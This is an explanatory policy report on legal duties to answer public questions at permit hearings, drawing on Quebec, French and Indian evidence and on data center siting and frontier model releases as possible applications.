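# Requiring AI developers to answer affected communities' questions in public

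## What a duty to answer is and where it came from

A duty to answer is a legal obligation on a company to reply on the record to questions from the public, before or after a decision. Most working examples come from planning and environmental law, since a company that wants to build a mine, a dam or a power line usually needs a permit, and the authority that grants the permit can set terms. Even in these fields, companies have no duty to answer at many public meetings, where residents speak for a few minutes each.

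Two meetings from early 2026 show the difference. On February 17, in Southaven, Mississippi, the state's environmental regulator held a hearing on 41 gas turbines that a subsidiary of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, wanted to run to power its data centers. About 30 people spoke over two and a half hours, none in favor. Nobody from xAI spoke (Rozier, 2026). On Grosse Île, in Quebec's Magdalen Islands, about 30 people came to a school gym to hear about a plan for four to seven wind turbines. A dozen of them had 25 questions for the developer, Nutrinor Gilbert Énergies, and for public bodies such as the environment ministry and the power utility. The commission running the meeting took almost three hours to get through them, the local broadcaster CFIM reported (*Grosse Île wind farm*, 2026).

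### Four devices

Officials tend to use "consultation" for at least four mechanisms, which differ in who must speak, to whom, and what happens if they don't.

| Device | Who must speak | To whom | What follows silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment hearing | Nobody; residents may | A panel or agency that listens | Nothing, for the company |
| Written comments with a required response | Usually the agency | Those who commented, in a published document | A court may send the decision back |
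| Question session | The company | The public, through an independent chair | The chair can press the point and report the gap to whoever decides |
| Written interrogatory | The party that receives the question | The party that asked it | A tribunal rules on the refusal and can order an answer |

The comment hearing is the most familiar of these. In New South Wales, Australia, the Independent Planning Commission tells the public that its panel presents no information at a hearing and is there to hear people's concerns. In Jasper County, Indiana, an applicant for a zoning change notes down the questions from the floor and then gets time to answer or rebut them, but doesn't have to use it. The weakness of this format was clear in Memphis in April 2025, at a county health department hearing on another set of xAI turbines. An xAI executive, who was not obliged to take questions, read out a statement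 on emissions standards and left before the public comments began, ProPublica reported. The local Tri-State Defender (2025) adds that a packed auditorium had jeered him loudly.

An American agency that is required to respond to written comments risks having a court overturn its decision if it ignores a significant one. But the duty normally falls on the agency, the answer arrives in a document, and the person who asked cannot follow up. Before the Memphis hearing, the Tri-State Defender told readers they could submit questions on a website and that federal law required an answer to each one before the meeting. This probably overstates the requirement, because American permit rules more commonly call for the response when the agency issues its final decision. The health department granted the permit in July 2025 and, according to ProPublica, did not publicly explain why.

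A question session puts the burden of answering on the company. Quebec's standing hearings bureau, the Bureau d'audiences publiques sur l'environnement (BAPE), has for years summoned the proponent (the company or public body that proposes the project) and taken the public's questions in one part of the hearing and its opinions in another, under the Gazette officielle du Québec's *Rules of procedure of the Bureau d'audiences publiques sur l'environnement* (2018). The replacement rules, which Publications du Québec printed in draft in May 2026 with a start date of December 1, state the duty explicitly. At an information session before any hearing, the proponent must "answer the public's questions in connection with the project." Other laws come close to stating the duty. India's 2006 rules on hearings, as reproduced by elaw.in, require the applicant's representative to open the meeting with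 a presentation and give everyone present the opportunity to seek information or clarifications from the applicant. They make the right to ask explicit but leave the duty to reply to be inferred.

The written interrogatory comes from the courts. Under the federal rules for American civil cases, the party that receives one normally has 30 days to answer in writing and under oath, and a judge can order a reply and punish a refusal. Utility regulators use the same device, often under the name "data request," when a power company applies to raise its rates or build a power line. Of the four devices, the interrogatory has the strongest enforcement. It is also the hardest to access, because only recognized parties to the proceeding can use it and they usually need a lawyer. Cross-examination is the spoken counterpart. Planning Panels Victoria, which runs formal hearings on large projects in that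 Australian state, lets any party question expert witnesses, though the panel may regulate the questions.

### Accountability and theater

People often describe all four devices as ways of holding a company accountable, but this uses the word very loosely. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines it more strictly in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union. He treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, a specific person or body to which the actor owes an account. The actor has to explain and justify what it did, the forum can question the explanation and judge the conduct, and the actor may face consequences.

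Scholars dispute whether the possibility of consequences belongs in the definition. Bovens thinks it does, because the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from merely handing over information. Only the possibility is required, so a company that gives a good account and suffers nothing has still been accountable. Bovens prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" so as to include ombudsmen, who often cannot punish anyone, and informal consequences such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. The forum does not have to impose the consequence itself. For example, an audit office exposes waste and a parliament then acts on it. A permit hearing with a question session works in a similar way, in that residents ask questions, a commission reports, and a minister or a council decides.

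Much of what is called accountability does not meet this definition, including publishing documents, which nobody in particular has to examine, and consultation, which collects opinions for a decision without requiring anyone to justify anything. The National Research Council's *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making*, an American study for three federal agencies, gives the goal of participation as improving the quality, legitimacy and capacity of environmental assessments and decisions. An agency could pursue all of that without the company ever replying to a resident.

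Bovens treats accountability as retrospective, which fits permit hearings badly because most take place before anything is built. At that stage a company can account only for what it has already done, such as the study it commissioned, the alternatives it rejected, and its record at other sites. It can be held to account for its forecasts and promises only later, if somebody has the power to call it back. Bovens allows that accountability also works by anticipation, and a company that expects to explain itself in public may well plan differently. But a duty to answer that ends when the permit is issued covers only part of the conduct residents care about.

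Theater is participation that officials hold and record but that cannot affect the decision or the company's later conduct. In Bovens's terms, it lacks consequences. This definition is narrower than the everyday insult, because residents can lose an argument at a genuine hearing. Mississippi approved the Southaven turbines three weeks after the comment period closed, and the NAACP, which opposed the permit, presents that speed as a sign of rubber-stamping. The speed is suggestive, but a board that listened and was unpersuaded could also have approved the permit quickly. A better test is whether anything people said could have led the board to refuse the permit or add a condition of approval, which is a requirement written into a permit whose breach can lead to a penalty or loss of the permit. People watching the hearing cannot tell whether that was possible.

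The older vocabulary for this complaint comes from *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) by Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on its Model Cities program for poor neighborhoods. Arnstein ranked participation on eight rungs by how much power citizens had over the result. Manipulation and therapy were at the bottom, followed by informing, consultation and placation, which she called tokenism, and then partnership, delegated power and citizen control. She classed public hearings as consultation and thought that on their own they were window dressing.

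By that measure a duty to answer is modest, because it gives residents no vote. Arnstein's article also shows how an official can answer residents without informing them. At a planning meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, black representatives pointed out that the city proposed four small playgrounds for the white district and two for theirs. An official responded with a long technical explanation about costs per square foot and available property. Most of the residents clearly could not follow it, and they endorsed the plan, although federal observers could see that the budget allowed a fairer split. The official's response would have satisfied a law that requires a reply but doesn't define an adequate one.

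### Where the duties came from

Most duties to answer are attached to an environmental impact assessment (EIA), a required study of a project's likely effects, published before the project is approved. The usual procedure has five steps. In screening, the authority decides whether a project needs an assessment, often from a list of project types. Quebec's list has nearly forty, according to *Projet de règles de procédure du Bureau d'audiences publiques sur l'environnement* (Déry, 2026), a cabinet memo by the province's environment minister. Scoping settles which effects the study has to cover. The proponent or its paid consultants then write the report. Officials and the public examine the report in the review, which is normally when hearings take place. Finally, the authority decides whether to refuse the project, approve it, or approve it with conditions.

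The timing of public questions matters. By the review stage, the company has usually chosen a site and paid for a design, so an awkward question threatens money already spent. At the scoping stage, the same question can still change what the company has to study. Quebec's 2026 reform moves toward earlier questions by putting the BAPE in charge of a public information period when a proponent first files its notice of intention. The BAPE's account of what the public raised goes out with the ministry's instructions for the study.

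In most places the law requires much less. The NCEA, the Dutch commission that advises governments on environmental assessment, describes the legal minimum as publishing the draft report, listening to feedback and publishing the final decision. These duties all fall on the decision-maker, so none requires the company to reply to anyone.

The reason lies partly in the origin of environmental impact assessment (EIA). The US Congress created it in the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to prepare a detailed statement of environmental effects before they take major actions that would significantly affect the environment, so the obligation fell on government from the start. Congress was responding to a surge of public concern, and the practice began before anyone had worked out a theory of its purpose (Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2004, *The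 interminable issue of effectiveness*). American courts then read NEPA as a procedural law that requires agencies to follow a set process but does not mandate any particular level of environmental protection. The model still spread quickly, and by 2004 more than 100 countries and numerous aid agencies practiced EIA. Procedural versions dominate worldwide, partly because governments find it hard to agree on substantive goals.

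The closest thing to an international standard for public participation is the Aarhus Convention, which European and neighboring governments adopted in Aarhus, Denmark, in 1998 under the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe. For a listed set of large projects, governments that join must tell the people concerned early, while all options are still open, and give them free access to the relevant information. They must let the public submit comments in writing or, where appropriate, at a hearing or inquiry with the applicant. The authority must then take "due account" of the outcome and publish its decision with reasons, and people whose participation rights it has ignored can go to court. These obligations are stronger than the minimum that the NCEA describes, but they too bind the authority rather than the applicant. The convention doesn't require the applicant to answer the public,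 even at a hearing, and only encourages companies to talk to the people concerned before they apply. Neither the United States nor Canada has joined.

A community benefits agreement (CBA) is a contract and requires no hearing. A developer promises community groups certain benefits or limits, such as local hiring or affordable housing, and the groups usually promise their support in return. In 2001, a coalition of neighborhood groups and unions in Los Angeles signed the first major CBA with the developers of a hotel and entertainment district beside the Staples Center arena. The developers needed city approvals, which organized opposition could have delayed. If a local government signs a similar contract and ties it to an approval such as rezoning, the contract is a public agreement. Both kinds can carry consequences for the developer, which a comment hearing lacks, though groups differ widely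 in how well they enforce their contracts.

### Two decisions about AI

A duty to answer could apply to AI developers' decisions about where to build large data centers and about whether and how to release frontier models. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and laws often define them by the amount of computing used to train them. Release here means making a model available for use and later changing its abilities, its safeguards or who may use it.

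A data center usually needs a local permit. In August 2026 the city council of Statesboro, Georgia, voted 3-2 to rezone almost 27 acres for one, with the mayor breaking the tie, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Mayor and council approve rezoning for Burkhalter data center by 3-2 vote* (2026). Two months later Charlotte, North Carolina, was considering extending its ban on new data center development by up to 11 months. Turner (2026), in *Ahead of data center vote, City Council hears from residents*, describes residents asking for the extension and workers asking the council to lift the ban. A company that refuses to answer questions takes a risk where officials have this kind of power, but they don't always have it. ProPublica found that the xAI building in Memphis already had industrial zoning and that the company had sought no tax incentives, so no elected body had to review the project.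 The public hearing came only with the air permit for the turbines.

Developers can usually release a frontier model without a permit, on a date they choose, although some American states now require them to publish safety documents. Because officials usually have no application to refuse or delay, a duty to answer for model releases would need its own consequences for developers who don't comply.

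## Checking whether hearings change anything

People at a hearing usually cannot tell whether it is only for show. To find out, researchers can follow many projects after their hearings and count what changed, or compare projects that had a hearing with similar ones that didn't. A comparison gives much stronger evidence, but very few researchers have managed one.

### What a hearing could change

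A hearing might change the decision, the project's design, the conditions of approval, the company's later conduct, or what the public knows. One of these can change without the others. For example, a wind company might get its permit but still move its turbines farther out to sea, or accept a strict condition and then ignore it.

Refusals are the easiest outcome to count, but when they are rare, the refusal rate would look much the same whether or not hearings did any good. Pande and Sudarshan found fewer than one rejection per 1,000 applications in the Indian records they collected for *Harnessing transparency initiatives to improve India's environmental clearance process* (2019). They had already reported in *Understanding Regulatory Cost and Effectiveness* (2017) that almost all Indian mines eventually get environmental clearance and that mines in politically aligned areas get preferential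 treatment. Regulators who hardly ever refuse can still make a company redo its plans, as India's expert committees often do.

To measure a change in design, a researcher compares the plans from before and after the hearing. This comparison can overstate the hearing's effect, because companies also redraw plans for other reasons, such as a new technology or a lost investor. It can also miss the effect, because a company that expects hard questions may fix its plan before it publishes anything.

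Researchers can compare the record of a hearing with the permit to see whether the conditions of approval reflect what people raised. Indian clearance letters contain general conditions, which apply to every mine, and specific ones written for the site. For example, a limestone mine in Chhattisgarh that got its clearance in 2014 had to monitor nearby groundwater and plant a green barrier around its edge. If villagers had asked about wells and dust, the match would suggest that the hearing might have influenced the conditions, although an expert committee could easily have thought of both on its own.

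Checking what a company does after a hearing requires site visits or satellite images. Indian mining companies must report twice a year on whether they are meeting the conditions of their approval, but many never send the reports.

Finding out whether a hearing changed what the public knows would require surveys before and after it, which none of the researchers discussed below carried out. The usual substitute is to count attendance and downloads. According to the CNDP's *Rapport annuel 2025*, the yearly report of France's national commission for public debate, people downloaded 11,915 documents during a debate about industry around Fos-sur-Mer, near Marseille. People could therefore probably get the information, but they may not have understood it.

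All five measures need a comparison with what would have happened without a hearing. This is difficult because a law usually applies to every project of a certain type at once, and the projects it doesn't cover tend to be smaller and less contentious.

### A natural experiment in Indian mining

A change in Indian law offered a way around this. From 1994, any mine larger than five hectares needed clearance from the central environment ministry, but only mines larger than 25 hectares had to hold a public hearing. On September 14, 2006, the ministry extended the hearing requirement to mines of 5 to 25 hectares. Mines of 25 to 50 hectares had held hearings all along, and the new rules otherwise put both groups in the same category.

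In India, the hearing takes place after the company has drafted its environmental impact assessment (EIA) and before it applies for clearance. The state pollution control board must advertise it 30 days ahead in a national and a regional newspaper, and a senior district official presides. The board films the event and the official reads a written summary aloud. The rules only imply that the company must reply at the hearing, but they require it to address every concern in its final EIA.

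Pande and Sudarshan used a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how outcomes changed after September 2006 for the smaller mines and for the larger mines, then subtracted one change from the other. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a busier ministry. The remaining difference estimates the effect of the hearing requirement, provided that outcomes in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

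The study had full records for 934 mines, but more than half were too large for the comparison. Smaller mines also disappeared from the central records as each state set up its own clearance body. That left 134 mines, 68 newly covered by the rule and 66 already covered. All but 14 had applied by the end of 2008, so the study is about the first years of the rule.

The economists used satellite data on fine particles in the air and vegetation at each mine. From monitoring stations on the nearest river, they got data on acidity and biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic pollution. They calculated how each measure changed from two years before clearance to two years after. They also used sudden drops in vegetation to date when a company started clearing its land, which is illegal before the ministry approves the mine. To assess costs, they looked at how long clearance took and what companies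 said their mines cost.

The estimated effect of the hearing requirement was not significant for any of these outcomes. Mines that applied after the 2006 reform got clearance about 31% faster than earlier ones, and they were 19 percentage points more likely to have cleared land illegally. But the two groups did not differ significantly in either respect, so these shifts are not evidence about the effect of hearings.

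### Why the Indian result is weak

"No significant effect" means that the data are compatible with zero effect, but here they are also compatible with a wide range of other effects. The hearing requirement's estimated effect on the time the ministry needed to clear a mine is 0.266 on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to about a 30% increase. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the estimate, is 0.20. The usual 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from about −0.13 to 0.66, so the data fit anything from clearance 12% shorter to clearance 93% longer.

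The economists simulated and reported the study's power, which is the chance that it would detect an effect that really exists. If hearings changed clearance time by 20%, a study of 134 mines would detect the change only about 33% of the time.

The economists' measure of approval time also leaves out the time the hearing itself took. Most records lacked the date when a company first approached the ministry, so they measured from the day it submitted its final EIA, after the hearing was over, to the day it received clearance. Their figure can still pick up an indirect delay, for instance if a hearing raised a problem that the expert committee then spent months on. They tried to rerun the analysis from an earlier starting point but found usable dates for 26 mines, only one of which had applied before the reform.

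The study was less able to detect environmental effects. Across 930 mines, the vegetation index at a site fell by about 0.02 after clearance. The standard error in the comparison that isolates hearings is also about 0.02, so the study would probably have missed the effect even if hearings had prevented all of an average mine's vegetation loss. It had almost no chance of detecting an effect on air pollution. Clearance raised fine particles at a mine by about 0.04 micrograms per cubic meter relative to the surrounding area, and the standard error in the hearing comparison is 1.24, roughly thirty times as large.

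For illegal land clearing, the economists could date the start of work at only 70 of the 134 mines. They estimate that newly covered mines became 7.5 percentage points more likely to obey the rule, with a 95% range from 32 points less likely to 47 points more likely. The river data come from the monitoring station nearest each mine, which was sometimes far away and downstream of other mines. The economists had no data on local jobs, roads, schools or clinics, so if villagers used a hearing to win a clinic, it would not appear in the results.

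Companies also avoided the reform. Mines under five hectares needed no clearance until the Supreme Court required it in 2012. Between 2006 and 2007, the number of new leases for mines of 5 to 15 hectares fell by 73, while the number for mines under five hectares rose by 242. This is roughly what would happen if companies were splitting 15-hectare mines into three. Pande and Sudarshan read it as strong evidence that companies expected the reform to be costly, which seems right. It's weaker evidence about hearings in particular, because companies that split their leases also avoided the reform's other requirements, which included site-specific instructions for the EIA and review by an expert committee.

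The splitting could also have affected the main result. If the riskiest small mines were the ones that left, those that stayed would have been easier to approve, which would hide some of any delay that hearings caused. The economists reran the analysis on narrower bands of mine size, farther from the five-hectare line, and still found no effects apart from one on costs, which they considered an aberration. *Lease Splitting and Dirty Entrants* (Balietti, Page and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same reform, found that the larger mines that stayed in the system started clearing land earlier than before. Anyone who writes a size threshold into a duty to answer should expect some companies to avoid the duty by staying below the threshold.

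It's also possible that the null result is correct because many of the hearings were bad. In one case, villagers who opposed a coal mine and washery in Chhattisgarh disrupted the hearing and left. The presiding official resumed it without notice in front of a few supporters, who appeared to have been brought and prompted by the company. The National Green Tribunal, India's environmental court, called it "a mockery of public hearing" and overturned the clearance. ICNL, an international organization that works on civil society law, describes Indian hearings as perfunctory. The expert committee's minutes typically record only that the issues raised were discussed.

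Some hearings do change what a company has to do. In one clear case from January 2015, the committee noted what people had said at a hearing about farmland, truck accidents and effects on children, and told the company to submit a revised plan. An analysis of satellite data from 134 mines would be very unlikely to detect this change.

Nobody has shown that India's hearings protect the environment, though that doesn't prove they fail to. As of 2019, Pande and Sudarshan knew of no earlier attempt to measure the effect of public hearings quantitatively.

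### What happened to French projects

France has a procedure that comes closer to a duty to answer and a long record of projects to follow, though it has no comparable experiment. Developers of projects above certain sizes or costs must refer them to the Commission nationale du débat public (CNDP), an independent authority. The CNDP either organizes a public debate lasting four to six months or tells the developer to run a shorter consultation under a neutral guarantor whom the CNDP appoints. The developer must answer the public's questions and afterwards explain which of the public's views it is adopting, which it isn't, and why. The developer still decides whether to go ahead. Between 1997 and the end of 2025, the CNDP organized 120 debates and oversaw 579 consultations.

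Jacques Archimbaud, a former vice-president of the CNDP, claims that after public debates developers drop a third of projects, heavily change a third and carry on with a third as planned. *L'importance du débat public et de la Commission qui l'organise* (Archimbaud, 2025) is an opinion piece defending the commission against politicians who wanted to shrink it. It gives no data, list of projects or period for these figures.

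The commission's own count of abandoned projects was far below a third. For its 25th anniversary, the CNDP (2022) reported that it had organized 104 debates, that developers had altered the design and main features of nearly 60% of projects, and that they had abandoned only three at the end of a debate. Some of the gap may come from developers who confirmed a project after the debate and quietly dropped it years later, but nobody can check this from the published totals. The 2025 annual report gives no count of dropped or changed projects, although an earlier CNDP annual report had a section that followed projects from referral to construction.

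*Débats publics autour des grandes infrastructures vertes*, by Jean, Brenon and colleagues at the French social research institute CRÉDOC, was published in April 2026. It covers 18 consultations held between 2019 and 2025 on offshore and onshore wind farms, battery and solar panel factories, hydrogen plants and a dam. The researchers collected 9,662 spoken remarks, online comments and written position papers, and used software to sort them by topic and score the emotions in them. Seventeen of the consultations concerned particular projects, and developers or the state had canceled or heavily amended six of these.

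CRÉDOC's figure is also about a third, but it measures something else. Two-thirds of projects were dropped or heavily changed in Archimbaud's version, and a little over 60% were dropped or altered in the CNDP's. In CRÉDOC's, the share is 35%, or six of 17, and it covers only green projects and includes short consultations as well as full debates. Even if the 17 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 59%. They are not random, because CRÉDOC kept only projects with enough material to analyze, which probably left out the quietest consultations. Only two of the 17 projects were complete, so others may still change.

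Among the 17 projects, the state canceled Rhônergia, a planned dam on the Rhône, in 2024. Developers moved a wind farm off the Nouvelle-Aquitaine coast, cut much of Horizeo, an energy complex near Bordeaux, and reworked two onshore wind farms. The sixth case appears to be Prologium's battery factory in Dunkirk, which is badly delayed. Jean and colleagues acknowledge that Prologium's investor revised the plans mainly because of a change in technology. Without the factory, the count falls to five of 17.

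Almost all the changed projects had drawn heavy participation. Their consultations tended to last longer, and people talked more about wildlife and daily life near the site. The language was also angrier, with an average anger score of 26 out of 100, compared with 20 for the other projects. Projects went ahead unchanged more easily where unemployment was high and the developer promised new industry.

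High turnout and anger are not enough to get a project changed. The debates about a wind farm off Nouvelle-Aquitaine and wind farms off southern Brittany each attracted about 4,500 participants. The developers moved the Nouvelle-Aquitaine wind farm, but the southern Brittany plans had not changed by the time of the study, even though that debate was angrier than most. Nearly 4,300 people took part in the debate about wind farms off Normandy, and those plans had not changed either.

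These patterns also don't show that the consultations caused the changes. Suppose a developer picks a bad site, residents turn up in large numbers to object angrily, and the developer eventually moves the project. Much the same could have happened if the residents had gone to court or lobbied their mayor. The bad site would have caused both the anger and the move, and the consultation would be where the anger became visible. Some proposals also collapse because the money runs out, with or without a consultation. Measuring what consultations add would require similar projects that had none, and neither Archimbaud nor the CNDP nor CRÉDOC offers any.

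A single case traced step by step can be more convincing than the percentages. In Nouvelle-Aquitaine, one of the main demands in the debate was to keep the turbines out of a marine park and a protected European nature site. The developers then decided to move the wind farm outside both and adopt most of the recommendations in the debate's report. They might have moved it anyway, but the demand, the recommendation and the decision are all on record, in that order, which is about the strongest evidence one project can provide.

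### Whether the developers answered

French developers have to reply, so the quality of their replies can be judged separately from whether they changed anything. The CNDP does this publicly. In September 2024, it issued an opinion that the electricity company EDF and the French state had given insufficient answers after a debate on a program of new nuclear reactors. The missing information became a major issue in the next two debates, about building reactors at Gravelines and Bugey.

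The Fos-sur-Mer debate got a more mixed verdict. It covered around ten industrial projects at once because residents had kept asking about their combined effect. In its opinion on the replies, *Debat public Fos Berre Provence* (2026), the CNDP found that developers had clarified their commitments to the area and that the port and some developers had been more precise about shifting freight off the roads. But answers about the area's industrial strategy often remained vague, and an analysis of the projects' combined impact was still missing, though the state and the port promised to continue work on it.

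In these opinions, the CNDP assesses whether a company has answered the public adequately, which is what a duty to answer is supposed to achieve. Most other systems have nothing like them. However, the CNDP judges only the participation and cannot give an opinion on the project. EDF announced its decision on Gravelines eight months after the commission had called its earlier answers insufficient. The public can quote a critical opinion at the next meeting, which may or may not embarrass a company into answering better.

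### Delay

Critics of public debates tend to say that they slow projects down. In December 2024 the French government published a draft decree that would end the obligation to refer industrial projects to the CNDP, to speed up factory construction. Les EPL's *Projets industriels* (2024) explains that these projects could still go through a consultation under the draft, but no longer a full public debate. Other critics complain that the public comes in too late to change anything. La Croix (2025) quotes a French advisory council that noted both complaints. They can both be true of a hearing held after the company has finished its design.

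Archimbaud replies that debates delay nothing, since engineers, bankers and lawyers keep working during them. He gives no figures either. The CNDP's annual report lists dates for the four debates that ended in 2025, which at least show how long the process took.

| Debate | Opened | Developers' decision | Time between | Cost of the debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravelines, two reactors | September 17, 2024 | May 20, 2025 | 8 months | €1.62 million |
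| Fessenheim, metal recycling plant | October 10, 2024 | July 7, 2025 | 9 months | €1.11 million |
| Bugey, two reactors | January 28, 2025 | September 25, 2025 | 8 months | €1.62 million |
| Fos-sur-Mer, group of projects | April 2, 2025 | December 18, 2025 | 8½ months | €1.17 million |

The debates cost very little compared with the projects. The Gravelines debate cost about 0.01% of the €16.9 billion that the reactors are expected to cost, and the Fessenheim debate cost less than 0.3% of the price of a €400 million plant. The time they take is a more serious drawback, and eight or nine months is an underestimate because it leaves out the preparation. The CNDP decided in February 2024 to hold the Fessenheim debate, which opened eight months later. EDF made its own decision almost 17 months after the CNDP's.

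How much of this time was delay depends on what the company would have done otherwise. If it would have spent those months on studies and permit applications, and could still do so during the debate, the debate added little delay. If its investors were waiting for the outcome, nearly all of that time may have been delay. Nobody has compared French projects that had a debate with similar ones that did not, so the dates give only a rough upper limit on the delay.

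India has better duration data, but they don't settle how much hearings delay projects either. By law, the hearing must be over within 45 days of the company's request. The median clearance took about 255 days among the 934 mines in the wider dataset, so a hearing that kept to the limit would be a modest part of the whole. The Council on Energy, Environment and Water, an Indian think tank that Pande and Sudarshan cite, attributed the delays in about 9% of the delayed projects it studied to problems with hearings. Often the company had not taken up what the hearing recommended, or the pollution board had been slow to arrange it. The 9% figure doesn't show what share of all projects hearings delayed, or by how long.

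Only the mine study has an estimate with a comparison group. It estimates that hearings made the process 30% longer, but the data are also consistent with a slight shortening or a near doubling. The claim that hearings mainly cause delay therefore has little support. They plausibly cause some delay, and a designer should assume they do whenever a company cannot prepare for the hearing while doing other work.

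### Conditions that recur

The broadest review of what makes participation work is still the National Research Council's 2008 study. Its panel concluded that when agencies do participation well, it improves the quality and legitimacy of decisions and can lead to better environmental results. The panel relied heavily on case studies, in which researchers usually pick the cases and often judge the success themselves. The conditions below draw on the panel's conclusions and on the Indian and French evidence, and none has passed a controlled test.

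**The questions come while the company can still change its plans.** The evidence that this timing matters is moderate. The National Research Council's panel stressed timing, and the Council on Energy, Environment and Water complains that Indian hearings come so late that they only delay the company and give opponents an outlet. It recommends another hearing at the scoping stage. In Nouvelle-Aquitaine, the choice of site was still open, and the developers moved the site. At Gravelines, some participants were weary and distrustful because Parliament seemed to have chosen nuclear power before the consultations finished.

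**Whoever makes the decision has committed to using the results.** The evidence for this is also moderate, for the same reason. The American panel found the pattern across many cases, but agencies that make such commitments probably differ in other ways. It listed agency commitment alongside adequate money and staff and a clear statement of what the process is for. A small example of commitment is the Indian committee's order for a revised mining plan in 2015, where it would usually have recorded a one-line minute.

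**Someone outside the company checks the hearing and the answers.** The evidence that this works is concrete but weak. India's environmental court canceled a clearance because of a sham hearing, so outside review can have consequences, but Pande and Sudarshan suspect that many other sham hearings go undetected. The CNDP's opinions on developers' answers are a milder form of review, and there is no sign yet that they improve developers' later answers.

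Hearings may be more likely to change a project when many people turn up and keep up the pressure, but the evidence is weak. It comes from 17 French projects, with clear counterexamples in Brittany and Normandy. French departments with heavy participation also have more retired people and more members of associations, so a duty to answer that works only when crowds appear will serve some places better than others.

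**People have the information and can get to the meeting.** The American panel and Indian court cases both support this condition, and it seems fair. But the evidence that a hearing must meet it to change a project is weak. Lesparre-Médoc was one of the two onshore wind farms that were reworked, even though the CNDP found that the public had trouble getting information from the developer. That trouble seems to have discouraged many people from taking part, leaving those with the firmest views to speak.

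**Somebody monitors what the company does after approval.** There is good evidence that companies' conduct gets worse without monitoring. Among Indian mines where economists could date the start of work, about 38% had illegally cleared land before the year they were approved. No one has tested whether a hearing followed by monitoring improves conduct more than monitoring alone.

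## Deciding who may ask

Whoever writes a rule requiring public answers has to decide whose questions the company must answer. The rule can allow questions from anyone who attends, or only from organizations that the authority recognizes, elected representatives, or residents chosen by lot. Each option leaves some people out, so it usually makes sense to combine at least two.

Quebec, France and India all let anyone attend and ask questions, which makes it hard for a company or an official to keep out an awkward questioner. But the people who turn up are rarely typical of the people affected.

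Recognized organizations can often do more with a question because they have staff and lawyers. In Wisconsin, the utility We Energies asked the state regulator to approve special rates for very large data centers. Scores of residents joined an online comment session in February 2026, where one said they had "very little power," according to WisPolitics' *Residents raise concerns on data center rate proposal* (2026). The environmental group Clean Wisconsin took part as a formal party. In April the regulator approved the rates with substantial changes that the group and other parties had proposed, according to the group's own *State regulators make substantial modifications to We Energies' AI data center tariff* (2026). But a neighborhood without an organization has nobody to ask on its behalf, and somebody has to decide which groups qualify, as with deciding who may sign a CBA.

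Elected representatives have a mandate and can be voted out, but they may want the project themselves. In New Zealand, the Hawke's Bay Regional Council, which regulates the region's rivers, set up the company that applied to build a large irrigation dam there.

To draw residents by lot, an authority typically invites thousands of people at random, then picks a group from those who accept that matches the population by age, sex and other traits. This gets much closer to a cross-section of the public, and the members have time to learn the subject. But usually only a small share of those invited accept, so some self-selection remains. A panel can also miss the people with the most at stake. If a site's closest neighbors make up 1% of a city, a panel of 60 drawn at random has about a 55% chance of including none of them. For an AI model's release, the organizers would first have to decide whom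 to draw from, because the people affected may live anywhere.

### Who turns up at open meetings

The best-known evidence on open attendance comes from housing. For *Who Participates in Local Government?*, Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019) collected the minutes of planning and zoning board meetings from 2015 to 2017 in 97 cities and towns around Boston. Massachusetts law requires detailed minutes, and most of these towns record every speaker's name and address. The researchers coded each comment on projects of more than one home as for, against or neutral, and found 83% of the 3,123 speakers in the state's voter file.

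The speakers were almost 59 years old on average, compared with 51 for other voters. The age gap with residents as a whole is probably larger, because people who aren't registered to vote tend to be younger. Women made up 43% of the speakers and 51% of the voters. The file doesn't record home ownership, so the researchers checked property records for the 85 people who had spoken in the town of Arlington. Renters were 39% of the town's population but 22% of this small sample of speakers.

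About 63% of the comments opposed the project under discussion, and under 15% supported it. In 2010, 56% of voters in the same places voted to keep a state law that lets developers of affordable housing bypass local zoning. The speakers therefore look much more hostile to building than the voters, though the comparison is loose because someone can support the law and still object to a particular building.

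Holding meetings online may not make the speakers more representative, though many people expected it to help, since nobody has to travel or find a babysitter. *Still Muted* (Einstein, Glick and colleagues, 2021) covers online housing meetings in the same towns between March and September 2020. The share of homeowners was 25 percentage points higher among speakers than among voters, and the share of people over 50 was 22 points higher. About 61% of comments opposed new housing and 13% supported it, almost the same as before. These were the first months of the pandemic, which hit renters and young families especially hard, so online access might help more in normal times.

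Martin and Venugopal (2026) get around part of this problem in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, for which they transcribed more than 25,000 council meetings in 115 California cities. Speakers there were also older than other registered voters and more likely to be male and to own a home, though by smaller margins than in Massachusetts. The widest gap was in race, with white people making up 62% of speakers and 46% of other voters. About a quarter of the speakers made 62% of all appearances.

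Most of the cities had introduced live remote comment in 2020, and many ended it at different times over the next four years. The economists compared cities that had ended it with those that hadn't yet. They estimate that ending it reduced the number of speakers by about 1.8 per meeting, compared with a norm of 16 before the pandemic. They call this a reduction, but the evidence is weak because the 95% range runs from about five fewer speakers to two more. They found no significant change in the overall mix of speakers either.

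That average seems to combine opposite effects. In cities where speakers had been older, their average age fell by 3.6 years when remote comment ended, presumably because some older residents could no longer take part. Where speakers had been younger, it seems to have risen. Remote access is therefore worth offering to people who cannot come in person, but it's unlikely to make an open meeting representative.

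### What it takes to ask a useful question

Residents also need to know what to ask. The hearing on the Ruataniwha dam scheme in Hawke's Bay shows how hard this can be. The government sent the proposal to a board of inquiry, which had nine months to finish. *Power dynamics in environmental decision-making for large-scale infrastructure projects*, a doctoral thesis (Ali, 2024), examined the submissions and hearing transcripts and surveyed people involved.

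The applicant planned to make up for lost bat habitat with artificial roosting boxes. A lawyer for the conservation group Forest and Bird asked the applicant's biologist whether there were any published studies of such boxes in New Zealand. He conceded that there were none in the peer-reviewed literature, only a government department's monitoring data from another region. The question exposed a weak point in the plan, but the person asking it needed to have read the evidence closely and to have the right to question the witness.

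Most residents had no lawyer or expert. One opponent of the dam told Ali that "no person with an average education and average financial circumstances can realistically participate." The opponent added that it was hard even to read and understand the application documents in the time allowed.

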